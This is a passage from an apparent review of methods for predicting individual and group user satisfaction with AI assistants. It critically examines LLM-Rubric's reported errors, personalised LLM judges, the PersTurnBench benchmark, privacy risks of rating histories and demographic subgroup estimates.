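where $\bar{\hat{y}}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the predictions and the true scores, $\sigma_{\hat{y}}$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The first two terms can't be negative, so the error can never be smaller than the third term allows. With a standard deviation of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.401, the smallest possible RMSE is $0.82 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.161}$, or 0.75.

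| Method, on synthetic dialogues | Correlation | Smallest possible RMSE | Reported RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's own satisfaction score | 0.182 | 0.81 | 0.856 |
| The same, with personal weights | 0.198 | 0.80 | 0.801 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.401 | 0.75 | 0.396 |
| Oracle without personal weights | 0.476 | 0.72 | 0.401 |
| Full oracle | 0.611 | 0.65 | 0.237 |

The results for the two simpler methods are within the limit, but those for every version that uses the extra questions are not. An RMSE of 0.396 would require a correlation of at least 0.88. The results on real conversations have the same problem, because a correlation of 0.350 implies an error of at least about 0.74, but the reported error is 0.422.

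The limit applies only if the error and the correlation come from the same pooled ratings. The paper describes the correlation as a test of whether predictions can rank pairs of a dialogue and a judge, which means pooling all judges' ratings. The main text and appendices give no other definition. The documentation for argolab's *LLMRubric*, a later code package that extends the method, lists RMSE and correlation among the outputs but doesn't define them.

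The reported errors would be hard to reconcile if the correlations were averages of separate figures for each judge. An error of 0.396 would be possible if differences between the judges' averages made up about 72% of the variance. But the language model's own score with personal weights can also learn those averages, so its error should then be below 0.45, rather than the reported 0.801.

Other simple explanations fail too. The 0.396 cannot be a mean squared error whose square root somebody forgot to take, because the smallest possible mean squared error is 0.56. Nor do the satisfaction scores seem to have varied less than the constant prediction suggests, since the standard deviations published for each assistant imply an overall standard deviation of about 0.8 for the real conversations.

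The calibration results suggest that the larger error is more likely to be correct. If predictions are right on average at every level, the first two terms of the formula are zero and the error equals the limit. Hashemi and colleagues found that LLM-Rubric's probabilities were well calibrated on the synthetic dialogues, so if the correlation of 0.401 is correct, the error on those dialogues should be close to 0.75.

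So the reported errors are more likely to be wrong than the correlations, though we would need the individual predictions to confirm this. If the correlations are right, LLM-Rubric explains about 16% of the variance on synthetic dialogues and 12% on real ones. It would still be better than the language model's own score, but much too inaccurate to replace asking the judge.

### Judges, topics and models outside the experiment

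LLM-Rubric has personal weights only for judges whose ratings were in the training data. This is enough for some purposes, such as comparing two assistants. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that a company could predict the score that each of a fixed group of trusted judges would give to every conversation, then average the predictions. Because the same simulated panel scores both assistants, neither benefits from getting more lenient raters by chance.

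For a new user, the network can use only the shared weights, and the version limited to those reached a correlation of 0.198. For products with many users, the researchers propose, but did not test, learning personal weights only in the last layer. A user who has never given feedback would then get the shared prediction, and each rating they gave could move it closer to their own judgments.

In an experiment with less training data, the network did reasonably well with a fifth of the ratings, or about six dialogues per judge, and had nearly stopped improving at four fifths. But this experiment removed ratings from all judges at once, so the shared weights also had less data. It doesn't show how many ratings a new person would need if the shared weights were already good.

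The judges also differed from ordinary users. They were professionals who talked about randomly assigned Azure topics and read the search results available to the assistant before rating a conversation. An ordinary user has a real problem to solve and may never open the sources, so they would probably weigh citations differently.

The language model is the limitation that has diminished most over time. On the real conversations, gpt-3.5-turbo's answers about redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns correlated with the judges' answers at only 0.03 to 0.06. Current models would probably do much better, although argolab's package still uses gpt-3.5-turbo by default. But better answers won't remove the need for personal weights. Even with answers from other people and isotonic regression to correct the scale, the correlation on synthetic dialogues was 0.482, well below the full oracle's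 0.611.

### Later methods that learn personal weights

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied on a much larger scale the difference between seeing qualities and weighing them. They used mostly language models as judges, and had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts its overall choice from its attribute judgments, with one weight per attribute.

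Models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the other one more insightful, so they probably split because they weighed specificity and insight differently. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 hand-picked cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

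Different weights explain much of the disagreement between models, but not all of it. Factual accuracy is an important exception to the averages. When models chose different winners, they agreed about accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation left out two models whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, along with any attribute judgment that changed when the order did.

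Fitting each model's weights on either half of the data gave nearly the same weights (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), while the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. But each model had made tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than any user will make.

Cao and colleagues also tested how many labels it takes to learn useful weights. They kept a model's attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in each dataset. With 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they tested. With 32 labels, two of the four did worse than with no adjustment. On the datasets where they examined this more closely, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. The labels represented each dataset's standard rather than one person's taste, but the results give a rough idea of how many labels are needed to fit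 87 separate weights. Wang and colleagues' users had rated only 72 turns each on average.

Several other methods learn weights from a person's choices between two responses. They give each response a list of features $\phi$ that is the same for every user, and each user $u$ a list of weights $w_u$. The probability that the user prefers response $A$ to response $B$ then follows CMADE's formula, with the weighted sum of a response's features as its score:

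$$P_u(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_u \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))}}$$

In the earlier example, the short response scores 2 points higher on conciseness and 3 points lower on citations. With Ana's weights of 0.7 for conciseness and 0.3 for citations, the weighted difference is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance that she prefers the short response. With Carla's weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is −2.0 and the chance is 12%.

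The methods differ mainly in where the features come from. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a set of base reward functions that each score a response differently. *FaST* (2025) discovers features in the data, scores them with fixed models, and learns only the user's weights. LoRe, which *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, learns the features as directions in a reward model's internal representation. These directions don't come with names, so finding out that Carla values citations takes further analysis.

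Keeping the personal part small also makes it easier to add new people. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) has many shared parameters and a short list of weights for each person, so it can adapt to someone outside the training data from a few examples. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which deals with image generation, writes each user's weights as $\lambda_u = G + b_u$, where $G$ is common to everyone, as in LLM-Rubric, and $b_u$ is the user's deviation from it. A penalty on $b_u$ keeps the weights of users with few recorded choices close to the average, much as shrinkage does for severity.

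Because these methods rely on comparisons, they can learn Ben's weights but not whether he would give the better response a 2 or a 4. Predicting his satisfaction also requires converting the weighted sum into his scores, which LLM-Rubric's last layer does.

Other recent work changes either the criteria or their weights, but not both for the same person. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) writes separate criteria for each user, then scores a response by the share of those criteria it meets, so every criterion counts equally. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares criteria in pairs to decide which are more important. Weighting criteria this way raised agreement with preference labels by up to 5.79% over equal weights, but the weights don't depend on who is judging.

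*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested personal criteria directly on satisfaction ratings. Five volunteers talked to role-playing chatbots and rated 5,133 turns. For each volunteer, a language model compared highly and poorly rated responses from similar situations, then wrote a rubric of what that person rewards and dislikes, including when each rule applies. Another model used the rubric to score new conversations. The rubric describes each rule's importance in words rather than with a fitted number.

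Most of the ratings were high, so an estimator could get a low error by always predicting something near the average. Zhu and colleagues instead took pairs of turns from the same conversation that the user had rated differently, and measured how often the predicted scores put them in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5. Comparing turns rated by the same user also removes the effect of how harshly that user rates.

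When the scoring model could see the user's next message, the personal rubrics averaged 0.613 and a general rubric averaged 0.507. Without that message, the averages were 0.551 and 0.480. The benefit varied widely among the five users, each of whom had rated about a thousand turns. The personal rubric reached 0.71 and 0.74 for two users but only 0.53 to 0.54 for the other three, and the general rubric did slightly better for one of those three.

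## Predicting one user's satisfaction from past ratings

Wang and colleagues' 2026 evaluator describes a user's standards in words, as Zhu and colleagues' rubrics do, but it adds a calibration step and statistics about the user's past scores. It requires no training, so it can make predictions for anyone who has already rated some conversations.

### How the evaluator works

Wang and colleagues used ratings from 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students, who held 1,833 conversations with assistants about recipes, gifts, trips and learning a skill. After each conversation, participants scored every response, and the average score was 4.23. For a score of 3 or lower, they also picked a reason from a list: too little detail, too little variety, request not met, unusable in practice, or other. Each participant had filled in a profile that included dining preferences and spending habits.

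To predict a user's scores for travel planning, the evaluator uses only that user's ratings from the other three types of task. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads the rated conversations, with the responses grouped by score, and writes a memory. It compares neighbouring groups to find what separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for this user. It also notes how strict the user is, which format they prefer, and which requirements are specific to them. The prompt forbids descriptions that would fit everybody. The memory also includes the user's average score and how often they gave each score.
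2. The same model then judges a new response, using the memory, the profile, the task and the last five messages. It first decides whether the response meets the user's standard for a 4. If so, it checks the standard for a 5, and if not, it chooses between 1, 2 and 3. It also writes a short reason.
3. CDF calibration adjusts the scores to match the distribution of the user's past scores.

The memory built from Ben's conversations about recipes and gifts might record that his ratings average 2.6 and that he gives a 4 only when a response includes prices. The judge could then correctly predict a 3 for a Porto plan without prices, but so could someone who knew only Ben's average. The memory is useful if it also lets the judge predict that Ben will rate the itemised budget higher than the link to the railway's home page.

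### Results on 90 users

The weak results reported earlier for generic judges came from this evaluator's main test, which covered 90 users and 6,474 turns. Every method that prompted a language model used Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Pearson | Quadratic weighted kappa | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on rated turns (ordinal version) | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.198 |
| Judge shown the user's similar past turns | 0.136 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
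| SPUR-style judge | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.296 |
| Best generic judge by correlation | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.221 |
| Copying the score of the user's most similar past turn | 0.328 | 0.299 | 0.236 |
| Memory evaluator | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.366 |

The memory evaluator did best on every measure, but copying an old score, without judging the new response at all, came close on correlation.

For comparison, flagging every turn as dissatisfied would give an F1 of 0.27 if about 16% of the test turns are dissatisfied, as in the whole collection. Only the SPUR-style judge and the memory evaluator beat that score. Calibration makes the memory evaluator flag roughly as many turns as the user would, so its precision and recall should both be near 0.37. About three in five of its flags would then be false alarms, and it would miss a similar share of the dissatisfied turns.

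Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the evaluator separately on 20 of the users.

| Version | Pearson | Quadratic weighted kappa | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| Memory | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.351 |
| Memory and mean-shift calibration | 0.353 | 0.339 | 0.393 |
| Memory and CDF calibration | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.405 |
| The same, with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.416 |

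Memory made the largest difference, but the version without it is a weak comparison. That version did far worse on the 20 users than the ordinary zero-shot judge did in the main test, where the judge reached a kappa of 0.175 and an F1 of 0.173. The evaluator's instructions refer to standards recorded in the memory, so the judge may be unable to follow those instructions without it.

Mean-shift calibration raised the correlation from 0.300 to 0.353 even though the judge already had each user's average, so the judge evidently hadn't made full use of it. A stronger model improved the correlation further but hardly changed the F1.

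### How much comes from the user's usual score

A memory can help predict Ben's satisfaction by recording what he likes or just by recording that he gives low scores. Three results would help separate these effects, but Wang and colleagues report none of them for the main data. Their test of the evaluator's parts does not include calibration without memory. An appendix lists baselines that predict a user's past average, but the results table omits them. The paper also defines within-user agreement but does not report it.

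The result for copied scores suggests roughly what these tests might show. Let $\rho$ be the share of score variance that comes from differences between users' averages. A score copied at random from a user's past has an expected correlation of $\rho$ with that user's new score. The user's average has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is higher because averaging removes the chance variation in single scores.

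CDF calibration gives predictions the same spread as the user's past scores, so the evaluator's correlation should be about

$$r = \rho + (1 - \rho)\,r_w$$

where $r_w$ is the correlation within one user's scores. A judge that ranked responses at random would have an $r_w$ of zero and still reach a correlation of $\rho$ after calibration.

Copying the rating of the most similar turn gave a correlation of 0.328. Some of that correlation comes from users' average ratings and some from choosing a similar turn, but the proportions are unknown.

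| Share of the 0.328 due to users' averages | Correlation from predicting each user's average | Evaluator's correlation within users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| A quarter | 0.29 | 0.30 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the method copies a single past score, users' averages are stable across task types, and all users' scores vary equally widely. If so, predicting each user's average would beat the evaluator's 0.360 unless averages account for less than about 40% of the 0.328. The evaluator may therefore be less accurate by this measure than a method that stores only one number per user.

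The F1 scores are more encouraging. The evaluator reached 0.366 for finding dissatisfied turns, while copying the rating of the most similar turn reached 0.236. If the judge ranked responses at random, the calibrated scores would do about as well as ratings copied from random turns, which should do no better than ratings copied from the most similar turn. So the judge probably recognises some of the responses that a user will dislike. But these may be responses that anyone would dislike, such as a link instead of a train time.

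Wang and colleagues tested calibration without memory on a supplementary set of 584 sessions, in which each user gave one score for a whole session.

| Version | Mean absolute error | Pearson | F1 for dissatisfied sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.05 | 0.159 | 0.515 |
| No memory, calibrated | 0.79 | 0.162 | 0.342 |
| Memory | 0.83 | 0.231 | 0.539 |
| Memory, calibrated | 0.73 | 0.236 | 0.459 |

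Calibration reduced the error more than memory did, but only memory improved the correlation, so memory adds something that calibration doesn't. But this result can't replace the missing row for the main data. Calibration barely changed the pooled correlation, which would have risen if the correction had captured real differences between users' averages.

### Using another person's examples as a control

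Researchers can test whether a memory contains personal information by giving the judge another person's memory instead. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *PERSONAJUDGE*, using examples instead of summaries. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of assistant responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and choose one response or "neutral". They then gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and had it predict 60 others.

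Compared with examples from other annotators, the annotator's own examples raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness. Both differences are statistically significant, so the examples contain some information specific to that annotator. But the method did not significantly outperform always predicting the annotator's most common answer. It was 1.9 points worse for harmlessness and 4.2 points better for helpfulness.

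He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The model predicted the annotator's exact answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness. They point out that a method that predicts the majority's answer would get all of these cases wrong, but random guessing among three answers would get 33% right.

Ten annotators did both tasks. How often each person answered "neutral" had a correlation of 0.73 between the tasks, but how well the model could predict each person had a correlation of only 0.18. With so few people, this is limited evidence that answering habits carry over between tasks more reliably than the other things that make a person predictable. The memory evaluator also has to transfer what it learns from one task to another.

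Accuracy levelled off after four examples, but adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices raised it by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 points for helpfulness. Adding logs of what they clicked and how long they read lowered accuracy.

These annotators were judging other people's conversations, whereas *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) had LLM judges predict people's reactions to output made for them. In the study, 21 computer scientists used a research assistant that inferred their interests from five papers they had chosen. Four LLM judges then received the same papers and context, plus six examples, and predicted whether the participant had liked each output.

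For every output that a participant disliked, the test included two that the same participant liked. Knowing who was generally hard to please therefore gave a judge no advantage, and a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. The test was deliberately difficult, because one of the two liked outputs was the one closest in style to the disliked output.

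### Judges that read a persona

Earlier personalised judges worked without past ratings. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave language models a persona, a description of a person with details such as education and ethnicity, and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. On PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in 75 countries, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time.

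The personas contributed little to that result. When GPT-4 received only the person's religion, which Dong and colleagues had chosen as an unimportant detail, it was again right 73% of the time. They explain that one response in PRISM is often clearly better whoever is asking. The full persona made more difference on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about people's opinions, where accuracy was 63% with the full persona and 59% with religion alone.

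Dong and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to persona sparsity: a description often leaves out whatever matters for the question. They asked the models to rate their own certainty from 1 to 100. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when its certainty was at least 80, but only 16% of its answers were that certain. A company could choose to trust only these high-certainty predictions, but it would have no reliable prediction for most cases.

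More recent personalised judges agree well with outside annotators. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two responses. An LLM judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time. In *PersonaCUABench*, two people gave satisfaction ratings within one point of a simulated user's on 78% and 80% of outputs. Like other tests against outside annotators, neither comparison measured agreement with the person described in the profile.

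Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that LLM judges can also overrate personalisation. They took facts about users from real conversations and had five models write responses with and without them. Three annotators rated the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, and every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Several judges also preferred responses that explicitly mentioned a user's interests, which made little difference to the annotators. The best judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings. This is close to what one could expect, since the ratings of the annotators, who weren't the users themselves, correlated with each other at only 0.325.

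### PersTurnBench

Wang and colleagues use their evaluator to compare assistants in a benchmark called PersTurnBench, which contains 300 turns from the 90 users' conversations. For each turn, the assistant reads the conversation up to that point and writes only the next response, and the evaluator predicts the score the original user would give it. The benchmark averages the scores for each user and then across users, so users with more turns don't get more weight.

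| Assistant | Average predicted score | 95% confidence interval | Predicted dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.81 | 4.74–4.88 | 1.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.80 | 4.72–4.87 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.79 | 4.72–4.86 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.69 | 4.60–4.78 | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.64 | 4.54–4.73 | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.63 | 4.51–4.74 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.47 | not reported | 8.0% |
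| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.43 | 4.30–4.54 | 13.7% |

An evaluator with a correlation of 0.36 could still rank assistants correctly, because random errors shrink when averaged. If its errors on single turns have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, averaging over 300 independent turns reduces that to about 0.05, which is less than Kimi K2.6's lead of 0.12 over GPT-5.5.

Errors that favour one assistant don't shrink in this way. If the evaluator overvalues long itineraries by 0.15 points, an assistant that always writes them gains 0.15 points however many turns the benchmark includes. The confidence intervals reflect variation between users but not this bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reviews evidence that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons can diverge from the quality of its rankings, and that bias can change a ranking even when accuracy is high. Adding judges may not help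 much. In that study's comparison of systems, a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people in the same cases.

The reported correlation also doesn't measure what a ranking of assistants needs. All the assistants respond to the same users, so knowing that Ben gives low scores doesn't help decide which assistant is better. Only the agreement within users matters, and by the estimate above that could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.30 or more. Even good agreement within users would be indirect evidence, because the original data has a human score for only one response to each request.

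The evaluator's small language model is another weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges understate the accuracy of models stronger than themselves and overstate the accuracy of weaker ones, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. An evaluator based on Qwen3-8B may likewise miss a wrong train time or underrate a better plan. It ranks Qwen3-8B's own responses slightly above MiniMax-M2.7's, which could reflect a bias toward its own style, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

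Wang and colleagues also gave three assistants excerpts from the user's earlier conversations. This lowered the average predicted score in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.09 points. They conclude that simply adding old excerpts to a prompt doesn't produce better personalised responses. But the responses may have suited the users better without the evaluator detecting it.

PersTurnBench is intended for screening assistants before testing them with real users. It could reasonably be used to drop an assistant with a much higher predicted rate of dissatisfaction than the others, but the order of the top six is too uncertain to guide a choice among them. A study in which the same users score responses from two or three of these assistants would show whether the evaluator ranks them correctly.

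### Reasons borrowed from other tasks

The evaluator's written reasons are sometimes about a different task. In one case, a user asked for an anniversary gift and gave the response a 2 because it didn't meet the request. The evaluator predicted a 3 and chose the same category of reason, but its explanation cited unmet travel and language-learning requirements from the user's other conversations. A test that compared only scores would count this as a one-point error, but an engineer who relied on the explanation would try to fix the wrong problem.

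More often, the evaluator identifies a real weakness that wasn't the user's main complaint. Wang and colleagues found that it chooses "too little detail" too often. This may be because missing detail is easier to see in the text than practical problems. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which first described these conversations, reports that users scored practical usefulness lower than detail or variety in every type of task except recipes.

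A model can make errors when it writes the memory or when it decides what to use from it. Zhang and colleagues had people check facts that a language model had inferred about users. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. When asked which facts should affect a particular response, annotators selected about 20% of them and language models selected 40 to 60%. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes such errors to language models' tendency to reuse whatever is in the prompt, even irrelevant preferences.

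A convincing reason for a prediction is also weak evidence that the prediction is right. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model Netflix users' viewing histories and asked it to explain why a user would play something from a row of recommendations, and then why the same user would skip the row. Of the 1,246 pairs of explanations, 77% contained no factual errors. The model could support opposite conclusions with true facts about the same person, for instance by emphasising either recent viewing or long-term taste.

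Training on what people did reduced the problem. Ziabari and colleagues trained a model to prefer the explanation that matched the user's choice, which improved its F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, by 32% over the untrained model's. For memories, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag unsupported facts and had the original model revise them. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

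### Users with few ratings

The memory evaluator has nothing to summarise for a new user, and even a modest number of ratings may include too few low scores. On average, each participant gave 11 scores of 3 or lower, and about eight of these would come from the three task types used for the memory. A user with ten ratings would have only one or two such scores, which isn't enough to establish what separates a 3 from a 4.

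Preferences between two responses may take fewer examples to learn. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a model that predicts which response a person will choose. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth didn't help. But like other methods based on comparisons, the model can't learn how strictly a user scores.

An assistant can also ask new users what they want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method that learns which preferences tend to occur together, such as detailed explanations and worked examples. It then chooses a few questions to ask and infers the answers to the rest. The inferred preferences led to 80.8% agreement with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a method based on reinforcement learning.

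### Privacy of rating histories

A memory compactly describes a person and may include their budget, diet and travel plans. Wang and colleagues kept names and payment details separate from the research data and searched the conversations for phone numbers and similar identifiers. They acknowledge that other personal information may remain in the text.

Removing names offers limited protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an AI agent that identified people with high precision from pseudonymous profiles and interview conversations. Ratings can also identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In groups of 1,000 users, knowing four or more of a person's ratings was enough to find their record at least 93% of the time, even when some of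 the known scores and dates were slightly wrong.

That attack works because people rate the same films elsewhere. A score for a private conversation usually has no public counterpart, so the conversation text and the memory written from it are probably a greater risk than the scores. A company could delete both and keep only how often each user gave each score, which is all that within-block calibration needs. The missing test of calibration without memory would show how much accuracy this would lose.

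## Estimating satisfaction for groups of users

Most users never give the dozens of ratings a personal estimator needs. A company can instead estimate satisfaction for groups of users, pooling the few ratings each member gives. Group estimates can also reveal that an assistant serves some people worse than others, which an overall average hides.

Grouping users can help a company find those who are badly served, even when it is almost useless for predicting one person's score. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores that differ by 0.3 points, and scores within each group have a variance of 1.25, as in the earlier invented figures. With 400 ratings from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the company can be confident that the gap is real. But knowing a user's group explains only 1.8% of the variance in scores. If you picked one person at random from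 each group, the person from the less satisfied group would be more satisfied about 42% of the time.

Some researchers group users by demographics such as age or ethnicity, which a company may know before a user has rated anything. Others use an algorithm to form groups from what users write or the ratings they give.

### Groups defined by demographics

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, and dropped 19 raters for careless work. The raters came from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They judged safety, not satisfaction, in conversations where someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into a harmful reply. Because everyone rated every conversation, a difference between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations.

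Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with each other most as measured by inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most as measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Multiracial raters agreed least by the second measure, but there were only 13 of them. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and found that some characteristics mattered more than others.

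*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings that are closer to satisfaction, because participants scored replies in their own conversations. The 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. After sending an opening message, participants saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Few other datasets link ratings to such detailed participant profiles, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to individual users, still relies on PRISM.

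The ranking of models changed with the participants' region. For example, a Mistral model gained seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model lost seven in Asia. Some of this is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants could hardly separate the top ten models. People also disagreed when they asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists. The most popular model among US participants was the favourite only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if all four models were equally good.

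Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a limited group chooses the model for everyone. They drew panels of 100 people, picked each panel's favourite model and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Compared with the choices of representative panels, the models chosen by panels of White participants suited the population better on average but left non-White participants worse off, which the average alone would not show.

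In the largest recent comparison, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at once and choose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

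Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a few extra wins could move a model several places. The figures also don't show how much people of the same age disagree, and comparisons can't show whether older people were less satisfied with every model.

A large difference between groups can still account for little of the total variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. But differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. On the log-odds scale, a factor of 5.5 is a difference of 1.7, while the standard deviation between tweets was about 6, if the 92% comes from the standard calculation for this kind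 of model.

Relevant experience may predict users' satisfaction better than standard demographics. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants' age, gender and education did not significantly predict how they rated language models' answers, but their experience of therapy did. People who had been in therapy for less than a year gave lower ratings.

### Predicting scores from a demographic profile

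A developer without ratings from a group might tell an LLM judge to answer as a member of that group. This works only if the model knows, or can learn, how members of the group judge things. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether training helps. They combined five datasets, including DICES, into a set of 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's label from the text and either the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the annotator, or both.

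For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographic details improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, adding demographics to the text did not improve predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gain from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them as an ID number would, so the model had mostly learned about individuals rather than groups.

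Without such training, a profile can make predictions worse. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 language models judge how polite, intimate or offensive texts were on a five-point scale. They compared each model's probabilities for the five scores with the scores that a demographic group had given. Their measure is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of points it would have to move. A perfect match gives 1.

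One example is an angry comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women had rated how offensive it was, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama predicted the scores they gave.

| Group | Actual scores | Actual average | Average predicted from the profile | Match without profile | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
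| Women | 1, 1, 3, 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The model predicted that women would find the comment much less offensive than men would, although the two groups' average ratings were the same. It also predicted an 84% chance that a woman would choose the lowest score, although the four women's ratings varied widely. Eight people are too few to show what men and women in general think, but the example illustrates how a model given a user's profile can predict a difference between groups that is absent from their ratings and underestimate the variation within a group.

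Without a profile, the models' predictions matched White and college-educated annotators best across all the texts. Adding a profile moved the predictions of instruction-tuned models, the kind that chatbots use, closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where profiles with two characteristics did more harm than profiles with one. Profiles seemed to make little difference when averaged over all groups, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

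*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that different models tended to agree with the same groups within a dataset, but that these groups changed from one dataset to another. A developer would therefore have to test for bias towards particular groups on the satisfaction ratings themselves.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures this stereotyping. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents to an American social survey, but 60 to 69% among respondents simulated by language models. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. A satisfaction estimator with this flaw would predict similar scores for everyone in a group, even though most of the variation is between members of the same group.

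### How Fu and colleagues find groups

When groups are found from users' behaviour, the developer doesn't have to guess which characteristics matter. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) is the most developed attempt to do this for satisfaction. It uses ESConv, a collection of conversations gathered from crowdworkers for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). In each conversation, one person, the seeker, described a problem such as a breakup or a job crisis, and another person, trained for the task, offered support. The seeker rated how helpful the supporter's messages were from 1 to 5 after every two messages, so the ratings describe human helpers, not AI systems.

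Fu and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. They place a conversation in the "majority" if more than 60% of its scores are high, and otherwise in the "minority". The majority contains 81.4% of conversations and the minority 18.6%. Their method adds written reasoning, clustering and reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model.

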